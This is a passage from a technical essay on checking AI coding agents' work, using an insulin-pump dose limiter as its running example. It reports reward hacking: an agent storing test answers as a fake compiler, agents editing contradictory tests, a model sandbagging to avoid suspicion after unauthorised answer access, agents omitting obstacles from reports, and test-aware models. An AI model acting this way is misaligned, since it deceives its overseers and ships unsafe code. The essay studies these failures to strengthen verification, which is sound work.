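| Same model, fresh context, program visible | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context, both phases | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| Another provider's model, fresh context, both phases | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The two-phase verifier that used the same model as the builder did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on 34. Sion and April had registered this comparison in advance, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006 after correction). However, it comes from only 12 faults, and there was no difference on the loan service, where both detected 14 of the 15 faults in every run. The verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5, did no better than the builder. Because the experiment tested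 only one pair of models, it cannot show whether GPT-5.5 was weaker at this task or whether using a different provider adds nothing.

The faults that the builder missed had a pattern. For example, the payment service lets a customer retry a payment with the same key, so that a lost connection does not cause a second charge. The key must be tied to the user rather than the session, because logging in again starts a new session. The builder's program handled this correctly every time, but its tests never checked it. Two of the seeded faults tied such a key, or a similar marker for paging through results, to the session. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the two-phase verifier detected them in 6 of 10 opportunities.

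Working from the specification also exposed ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The same-model verifier flagged that point in three of five runs when it worked from the specification alone, and in all five when it did both phases. The builder never flagged it. For the pump, a question such as "Does 'any 60 minutes' include periods that cross the hour?" could be more useful than hundreds of tests, provided someone who knows the clinical answer sees it. But no verifier flagged Sion and April's own example of an open question, whether an administrator may read every document.

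The extra tests also caused false alarms. If the company had blocked a release whenever any test failed, the two-phase tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Much of this was due to a defect in the harness, the software that ran the tests. The harness called the verifiers' tests without input values, so the many tests that needed them failed on every program. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. The builder's replies revealed the defect by attributing the failures to the way the harness called the tests. After Sion and April ran the same tests properly, the two-phase set would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. When a single failure stops a release, even a few false oracles can block a correct program.

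Those false oracles made up 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests, and most of them required behaviour that the specification left open. Weaker models do much worse. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports that only 35% to 51% of the tests Gemma generated for a set of programming tasks were valid.

The main limitation is that the builder never produced a faulty program. All 15 of its final programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. Sion and April could therefore measure how often the tests would block a good release, but not recall, the share of bad releases the tests would stop. The 95.4% detection rate is for small edits made to a correct program, and an agent's real mistakes may be quite different. The experiment also provides no evidence on shared misreadings, because the builder did not misread anything. It demonstrates only incomplete self-testing, on three small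 services with precise specifications.

Hamdi and colleagues did have faulty programs to work with, and they tried a similar separation. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them from the task description without seeing the source code. Six of 85 submissions were wrong, and ten were wrong when the models swapped roles. Working alone and without running any code, Fable had been wrong in about 13% of its attempts and Astra in about 18%. The pairs did better, but some of the improvement probably came from being able to run the code.

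### Coverage and mutation testing

The usual way to judge model-written tests is by coverage, the proportion of the code that they execute. Suppose the limiter has a rule to refuse any request that would bring the total steps delivered above 1,000. One test requests 200 steps after 300, and the limiter delivers them. Another requests 200 after 900, and the limiter refuses. Together, the tests run both branches of the rule and achieve full coverage. Deleting the expected results from the tests would not change their coverage, because coverage records only which code ran.

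Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect faults. A tool makes a small change to the program, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests again. If at least one test now fails, the tests have killed the mutant. Suppose the tool changes "exceed 1,000" to "reach 1,000". The mutant wrongly refuses a request that brings the total to exactly 1,000 steps, but both tests still pass, so the mutant survives. This shows that neither test checks the boundary. A third test, which requests 100 steps after 900 and expects delivery, kills the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding those that behave exactly like the original program.

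Tests that don't increase coverage can still catch faults that existing tests miss. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that uses a language model to invent faults related to a stated concern, such as a privacy leak, and then write tests that catch them. The researchers applied it to 10,795 classes, or units of code, in Meta's Android apps. ACH produced 571 tests, each of which caught an invented fault that no existing test could catch. Of these, 277 executed no new lines, so a company that kept only tests that increase coverage would have discarded almost half of them.

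A program with a high mutation score can still be incorrect. The tool changes the existing program and treats its current behaviour as correct. Tests for the clock-hour limiter, including the one that expects 10 ml at 11:01, could kill every mutant and score 100%. Mutation testing cannot even use a test that exposes the real fault because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, it has to start from tests that all pass.

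Zhao and colleagues also checked how well mutation score and branch coverage predict the detection of real faults. They had 11 models generate more than 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known historical faults. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests scored higher on either measure tended to catch more real faults. The correlation across models was 0.86 for both measures, so mutation testing had no advantage there. Among test suites by the same model, both correlations were weak. When the models saw the faulty code, coverage was almost useless for predicting whether the tests would expose the fault.

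Hamidi and colleagues likewise found that choosing tests by mutation score worked only marginally better than choosing them by coverage, and they suspect models make different mistakes from those mutation tools imitate. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder's tests had a median mutation score of 95.2% and still missed about 15% of the seeded faults. The pump company can therefore use surviving mutants to find specific gaps in its tests, but a good mutation score is poor evidence for a release.

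### Filtered tests in industry

Companies that use model-written tests at scale filter them before accepting them. Meta's first system, TestGen-LLM, kept a test only if it compiled, passed repeatedly and increased coverage. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) reports that 75% of the generated tests compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. Engineers then accepted 73% of the tests it recommended. In trials of a later Meta system, ACH, engineers also accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, the concern ACH was meant to address.

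Other companies report similar or higher rates. According to *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026), engineers at one company adopted 2,730 of 3,196 generated test scripts (85.4%), and some of the scripts later exposed real faults. *EmbC-Test* (2026) covers C code for embedded devices, which is closer to the pump's software. It reports that 94.4% of the generated tests were usable with at most minor changes, and it recommends that engineers review and adjust every draft.

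These rates show that the tests save engineers work, but not how many faults the tests catch. The filters also limit what the tests can find, because TestGen-LLM and ACH both discard any test that fails on the current program. This makes sense for tests that protect working code against later changes, but it removes every test that would have revealed an existing fault.

When an engineer proposes a change, Meta's newer system generates tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Such a failure may reveal a fault or just a change the engineer intended. In a study of 22,126 generated tests, Becker and colleagues used fixed rules and language models to screen out likely false alarms, which cut human review by about 70%. They then sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the new behaviour was intentional. Eight of the changes were faulty, and four of those would have caused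 serious failures. The other engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss the message.

Here the model finds the input and a person supplies the oracle. The same method would work for the pump. If an agent's change made the limiter forget its count after a power cut, a generated test could show the engineer that the old version refuses a request for 2 ml after the restart and the new one delivers it. An engineer who knows the requirement could immediately say which is correct. But the method needs an earlier version that behaves correctly. If the first limiter already counted by the clock hour and the new one does the same, both versions deliver 10 ml at 11:01, so there is no difference to ask the engineer about.

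## What if the model works towards passing the checks?

Suppose the pump company tells its agent to keep revising the limiter until all 40 tests pass. The agent stops at the first program that passes, whether that program keeps every patient within the limit or only gives the right answer on the 40 test inputs. Sion and April point out that far more programs pass a finite set of tests than satisfy the specification behind them. Stopping at the first pass does nothing to favour the programs that do both.

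Training can make this worse. Developers improve coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, often by running tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If an attempt exploits a weakness in the tests and scores as well as a real solution, training reinforces both equally. The result is reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. Tests by an independent author offer less protection against reward hacking if the agent can read them.

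### The gap between visible and held-out tests

Researchers measure the problem with held-out tests, which test the same specification but which the builder of the software never sees. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, define the gap for a program c as

Δ(c) = s_visible(c) − s_held-out(c)

where s is the share of tests that the program passes. Suppose five agents each write a limiter, and the company has 10 visible tests and 20 held-out ones.

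| Limiter | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 0 points |
| D | 10 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 30 points |
| E | 10 of 10 | 6 of 20 | 70 points |

Limiter D handles a power cut and a change of syringe, but loses its count if the power fails during the change. Limiter E returns stored answers for the ten visible inputs. The average gap is 20 points.

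Sion and April define the gap more strictly, as the probability that a program passes every visible test minus the probability that it passes every hidden one. All five limiters pass the visible suite and three pass the held-out suite, so the gap by this definition is 40 points. A limiter that fails six tests is no more fit for a hospital than one that fails 14, so this figure is more useful to whoever signs the release.

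Neither number shows why a program failed. D's author may have tried hard to write a limiter and made a mistake, while E's author did not try to write one.

### Large programs and long searches

SpecBench applies the first definition to 30 programming tasks, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests, 59 per task on average, check one feature at a time. The held-out tests, 93 per task, combine those features in ways the specification requires. The agents ran on models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

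Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, regardless of how Zhao and colleagues organised its search for a solution. Models with better general test scores had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, but even the best had some gap. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten did not exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in task size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

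Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test results reward hacking, which is too broad. When they read the generated programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had built the features separately and never made them work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping function could not use columns that its joining function had produced. That is poor engineering, which a rushed human team might also produce. The distinction hardly matters for the release decision, because in either case the program is worse than its passing checks suggest.

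In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software discarded the real compiler because it had the lower visible score. So a company that runs several agents and keeps the version that passes the most tests may be selecting for this kind of program, even if most of the agents are not exploiting the tests.

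Held-out tests can become less reliable in the same way with repeated use. Suppose a faulty limiter has a 10% chance of passing the held-out suite, and the company tries up to 20 faulty limiters, stopping if one passes. If their chances are independent, the probability that one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The company therefore needs to count how often it has used a held-out suite to choose or reject candidates, and to keep some tests for a single use at the end.

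One remedy, showing agents more tests, had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

Asking the agent to check itself for cheating was no more reliable. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents rewrote short programs for graphics processors to make the programs run faster. In 73.8% of cases, the new version ran faster in the benchmark the agent could see but ran no faster, or failed, in a realistic workload. Having the model review its own history after each apparent improvement cut this rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

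Human supervision does not close the gap between visible and held-out test results either if people rely on the same tests as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of 186,000 lines under continuous human guidance, and the compiler passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected. The well-known suite contains only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisors saw a failing test that would have revealed this problem. A pump company could make the same mistake by testing its limiter only with well-formed dose commands.

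### When a test contradicts the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separated deliberate shortcuts from honest failures by changing the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. The changes either altered one expected result or added a second test that required a different answer for the same input. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had broken the instructions.

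GPT-5 passed 76% of the multi-file tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short, single-function tasks with one altered result. Some agents edited the tests, while others left them unchanged and wrote code that behaved differently when tested.

The conditions of the work changed these rates a great deal.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5's rate before | GPT-5's rate after |
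|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short, contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Multi-file, contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
| A way to flag the task for a person and stop | Multi-file, contradictory tests | 54% | 9% |

The instructions may explain part of the 92% rate. The loosest version told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that chose the tests was still following half of its instructions. Shortcuts taken under the stricter versions can't be explained this way. The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped GPT-5. Hiding the tests reduced the rate almost to zero for the models Zhong and colleagues tried, but it also made them worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and prevented edits, but it didn't prevent the other shortcuts.

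In the pump's pipeline, a contradictory test could come from an earlier mistake. The clock-hour test, which passes only if the limiter delivers 10 ml at 11:01, contradicts a specification that uses a moving window. An agent told to get every test passing, with no way to report a bad one, has a reason to restore the dangerous behaviour.

These models are now old, but the behaviour has continued in newer ones. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its standard agent set-up and detected a higher rate of cheating than it had for any other public model. The model had built features into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model had similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely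 to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. A release manager who reads the agent's report and not the code might therefore miss those obstacles.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A program can fail a held-out test without being wrong. In a small pilot before their main experiment, Sion and April gave their builder 20 short tasks from two public benchmarks, and it passed the hidden tests on 19. It failed the other because the hidden tests required a particular result for a negative input, and the task description didn't specify one. That one bad suite produced an apparent gap of 10 points on its benchmark. In the main experiment, some of the verifier's tests required a service to accept passwords containing characters that a computer cannot encode, though the specification didn't specify whether it should.

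Such tests also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose 5 of 100 benchmark tasks have false oracles. An agent that always follows the specification can score at most 95, while an agent that does whatever the tests require can score 100. A buyer who chooses by score would pick the second agent. A score above 95 is evidence against an agent, but the buyer can't know this until somebody finds the five bad tasks.

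The same distortion occurs in training, where a false oracle penalises honest attempts and rewards cheating. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a suspicion that many automatically graded training tasks are malformed or impossible, and so mainly teach models to cheat. It also recounts an experiment, published in August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to exploit graded tasks of many kinds. In situations that involved no grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. But when Qi and colleagues told it that a grader would score the result, and made the grader visible, they could get it to do these things too. This is fairly reassuring for ordinary conversations with such a model,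 but less so for a build and test pipeline, where the model is graded and can see the grader.

### Why Sion and April found no gap

Sion and April's main experiment showed no gap, because the builder never produced a faulty program. Several differences from SpecBench could explain this. Their services were small, and SpecBench's gaps were smallest on small programs. After a first pilot, they revised one specification to state four subtle interactions precisely. The builder had only a few rounds of revision, and no search software chose among competing versions by visible score. The builder's model was also newer than the Claude model in SpecBench. Sion and April suggest that a strong builder and precise specifications may have suppressed the gap.

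Their result is also compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If the 15 programs were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18%. Since the programs covered only three services, the true bound is probably higher. The experiment shows that a capable agent with a small, clear task does not necessarily exploit its tests. Writing the limiter alone might be such a task, but writing the pump's complete software probably isn't.

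### Models that side with their grader

An agent can produce correct code because the developer wants correct code or because the grader rewards it. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can tell from the code which reason applies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

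The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, makes two copies of a model and trains each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. Both copies then do the same tasks. If G is the grader, D the other party and R the rate of some behaviour f, the measure is

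R(G prefers f, D opposes it) − R(G opposes f, D prefers it)

A positive difference means the model tends to do what the grader prefers. For most comparisons, the team converts the rates to log-odds to compare more fairly behaviours that start out rare or common. The prompt doesn't state the grader's preference, although that would be simpler, because a capable model might recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

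In one task, a model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish the job only by breaking the promise. Researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. The earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For the later version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

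The trend was similar for choices of coding style with no right answer. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly favoured the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. To check the method, the team trained models to please a known party, and the method identified the right party in each. An open model that others had trained to exploit tests shifted towards the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

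None of this gives a rate for a product that a pump company might buy, because developers add safety training before release. The invented documents may also have side effects. Both sets made broken promises much rarer in the earlier version of o3, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. But Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking in newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. A model in Anthropic's Claude Mythos series gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. An engineer who looks only for implausibly good results would miss that case.

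### How the habit spreads in training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that the grader never scores, as long as the habit tends to accompany high scores. Suppose that in 20% of its attempts a model works out what the grader will check. These attempts earn 0.8 on average and the others earn 0.6. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the new share is

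(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%

After ten such rounds, the share is about 82%. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the same change for the first round. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward. Here that is 0.032 / 0.64 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

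*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to the training of language models. One experiment used a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and rewarded actions for a hidden quality. A separate trait, which the reward ignored, rose when it was positively correlated with that quality and fell when it was negatively correlated. Real training is more complicated because one update can change many behaviors at once.

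Asking "what does the grader check?" may be especially likely to spread because it helps with so many tasks, whereas a trick for sorting lists helps only with sorting. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which greater variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it was very rare at first. Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to have this effect for the same reason. If they are right, developers face a trade-off, because they also need varied tasks to make a model generally useful.

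Training in good behaviour can generalise too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training on truthfulness, transparency and similar traits to its usual process. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some for reward hacking and deception. But a model that has learned to satisfy graders should also do well on benchmarks. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean less cheating or better concealment, and we can't tell which from the benchmark score alone.

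### A tool that responds to being tested

Tool qualification assumes that a tool behaves in trials as it will in use. This assumption is so natural that engineers rarely have to defend it. A compiler, for example, translates a program the same way whether or not an assessor is watching. The 3/n rule for failure-free trials also depends on this assumption, because it uses trial results to set an upper limit on the failure rate in real work.

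Now suppose a coding agent recognises a fraction q of the trials as trials and never fails those. Only the remaining (1 − q)n trials provide evidence about its ordinary work, so the 95% upper bound becomes roughly

p ≈ 3 / [(1 − q)n]

After 2,000 clean trials, the bound rises from 0.15% to 1.5% if the agent recognises nine in ten of them as trials. If it recognises them all, there is no bound, however many trials the company runs. Nobody can currently give a reliable value for q, the share of trials the agent recognises. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed, so q may be rising.

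The company can reduce the problem by using real work as its trials. After the agent has finished, the company could pick one change in ten at random and have engineers verify it completely. The agent cannot recognise a trial that nobody has chosen yet. But it might behave differently if the checks stopped, so the company would have to continue them for as long as it relied on the failure rate. It would also have no definite information about the nine changes that nobody checked. As with any trial, an exploit counts as a failure only if the engineers detect it, so they need a checking method that the agent cannot access. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses this kind of method for 38 research tasks. The agent can read its own scoring program, and in some cases edit it, but a second evaluator in an isolated environment recalculates the result from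 data that the agent never had.

Mistaking real work for a test can be just as dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models were running without the security safeguards of released products. Nothing in these cases suggests that a model had decided to break out of the test environment. For a pump company, the equivalent would be an agent that treats a real pump as a simulator because its instructions say it is one. The company should therefore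 make sure that the test environment cannot reach a pump in service, whatever the agent has been told.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company that cannot establish how an agent will behave outside its trials might turn to the developer's own evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed examples. Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that depart from what the developer intended, resembles an assurance case, with eight main claims and several levels of supporting claims. One main claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and their test results. Anthropic says each of these makes such misalignment only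 unlikely or somewhat unlikely, so concluding that it is very unlikely requires the four to be at least partly independent. A model that recognised its tests would undermine the claim based on test results, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more common than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to conclude that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.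 Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept their conclusions.

The report and the review concern catastrophic harm, so a pump manufacturer could cite them as background but not as support for a claim about release 4.2. A model can pose little risk of catastrophe and still write a limiter that works only on the tests it has seen.

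## Does a second model give independent evidence?

If a pump company cannot rely on a model to check its own limiter, the obvious next step is to have a different model check it. How much this adds depends on whether the second model detects the mistakes that the first one makes. Two models can make the same mistake even if they have different names, makers and instructions.

### Kinds of independence

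Safety standards define independence mainly by who does the work. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, describes three kinds. Verifiers have technical independence if they form their own understanding of the problem, managerial independence if they decide for themselves what to examine, and financial independence if the developers cannot cut their budget. DO-178C, the aviation standard, counts a verification activity as independent when someone other than the item's developer performs it, and allows a tool to take that person's place. These rules work partly because two people rarely think exactly alike, which is less safe to assume of two sessions of the same model.

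A pipeline that uses agents therefore needs finer distinctions.

| Independence of | What the company separates | What builder and checker may still share |
|---|---|---|
| People | Different people or agents build and check | The wording of the requirement, and the same textbooks |
| Organisation | The checkers have their own managers and budget | The model, if both departments buy it from one supplier |
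| Context | The checker starts without the builder's conversation and notes | The model's habits, and any document that both read |
| Model | The checker runs on different weights, perhaps from another provider | The specification, and much of the training data |

A company can arrange all four, but it cannot arrange independence of failure, which is a statistical property of the results. Failures are independent when the chance that builder and checker both go wrong on the same input equals the product of their separate chances. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, warn that people often confuse the decisions a manager makes with the effects they hope for. Separate teams may write different-looking programs with different faults, but all that matters in use is whether the programs fail on different inputs.

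### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers first met this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run, and a voter selects the majority's answer. If versions fail independently and each fails on one input in 1,000, two particular versions both fail on one input in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same fault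 from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that about 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

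Copying between classmates does not explain the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined, because they all involved programs from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 180 degrees or zero if they do. More than one programmer checked for 180 degrees but forgot zero. One of their programs failed 231 times and another only 37, because the rest of the calculation was different, but the program with 231 failures failed every time the other did.

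Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, partly because it used students instead of professionals, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Bishop (1995) points out in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the experiment's launch program combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. Errors in different versions then tend to become visible on the same inputs, even if the errors are unrelated. Bishop thinks the launch program may be close to a worst case in this respect. But he also reviews experiments on flight control and navigation programs, which hide errors much less, and dependent failures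 limited the benefit of voting there too.

### Why separate work is not enough

A year before that paper, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically why we should expect separately written programs to fail together. It assumes that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program picked at random from all those that developers might have written fails on input x. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calls θ(x) the difficulty of x.

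Now suppose two teams work in complete isolation. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and one team's failure has no influence on the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, however, nobody knows which input will come next. The probability that both programs fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, and by the definition of variance

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

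The first term is what independence would give. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

To see how large the second term can be, suppose 1% of inputs each cause 10% of versions to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures.

- The mean difficulty is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so a single version fails on one input in 1,000.
- Independence would put joint failure at 0.001², or one in a million.
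- The true figure is the average of θ², which is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

The two versions fail together a hundred times more often than they would if their failures were independent, although neither team knew anything about the other. When one version fails, the input is probably difficult, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%. Voting among three such versions would reduce failures by a factor of about 3.6, compared with more than 300 if their failures were independent.

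Adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable. If more than half of all versions fail on an input, a larger vote is more likely to choose the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of agents read the pump's "any 60 minutes" as a clock hour. A majority of three will adopt that reading 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68% of the time.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input then has one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the probability of joint failure becomes

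P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but unlike a variance it can also be negative. Suppose each method has a 10% failure rate on 1% of inputs, as before. If the two sets of hard inputs are the same, joint failure is again one in 10,000. If half of each set is shared, it is one in 20,000, and if the sets do not overlap, it never happens. Two methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* argues the same for redundant systems in general.

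Bishop describes a real, unplanned case of negative correlation. In a project on nuclear reactor protection, a fault in one program could only produce a false 1 and a fault in the other could only produce a false 0, so the two never failed together. A company can learn from the models what to look for, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that engineers can rarely estimate θ(x), because they would need many separately written programs. Agents can now produce such programs with little effort. A company could generate 200 limiters and count how many deliver 10 ml at 11:01 after delivering 10 ml at 10:59, although somebody would still have to know that the second delivery is wrong.

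### Forty-eight programs by agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the launch experiment with agents in place of students. The researchers gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, and asked each model to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests.

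Individually, these programs were better than the students', and 27 of the 48 never failed across a million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Changing the language or the agent system did not remove the overlap. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs when both came from the same agent system, and 55% did when they came from different systems.

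The main cause was a single mistake in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a faulty program reports that they do not. The mistake affected only about 420 of the million inputs, so a program with it had about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

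Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful engineering.

The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures by single programs. Without it, single programs failed 173 times on average. Ron and colleagues' figures imply that groups formed from the other 47 programs failed between 112 and 140 times on average, a reduction of between a fifth and a third. Much of the benefit of voting was therefore protection against one bad program. That protection is still useful, because all 48 programs had passed the acceptance tests and nobody could have identified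 the bad one beforehand.

The groups that never failed have a similar explanation. In 10,296 of them, at least two of the three programs had no failures, so the third could not make the group fail. All the other groups, 7,000 in total, had at least two faulty programs. Only 1,548 of these avoided failure, because their programs' faults showed up on different inputs.

The students' programs gained much more from voting than the agents' programs did. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculate from Knight and Leveson's data that groups of three failed 19 times less often than single programs, or 11 times less often with the worst program excluded. Before voting, the agents' programs had fewer failures, but one shared mistake caused a larger share of them. Both comparisons rest on one small problem, and Ron and colleagues generated only one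 program for each combination of agent, model and language.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

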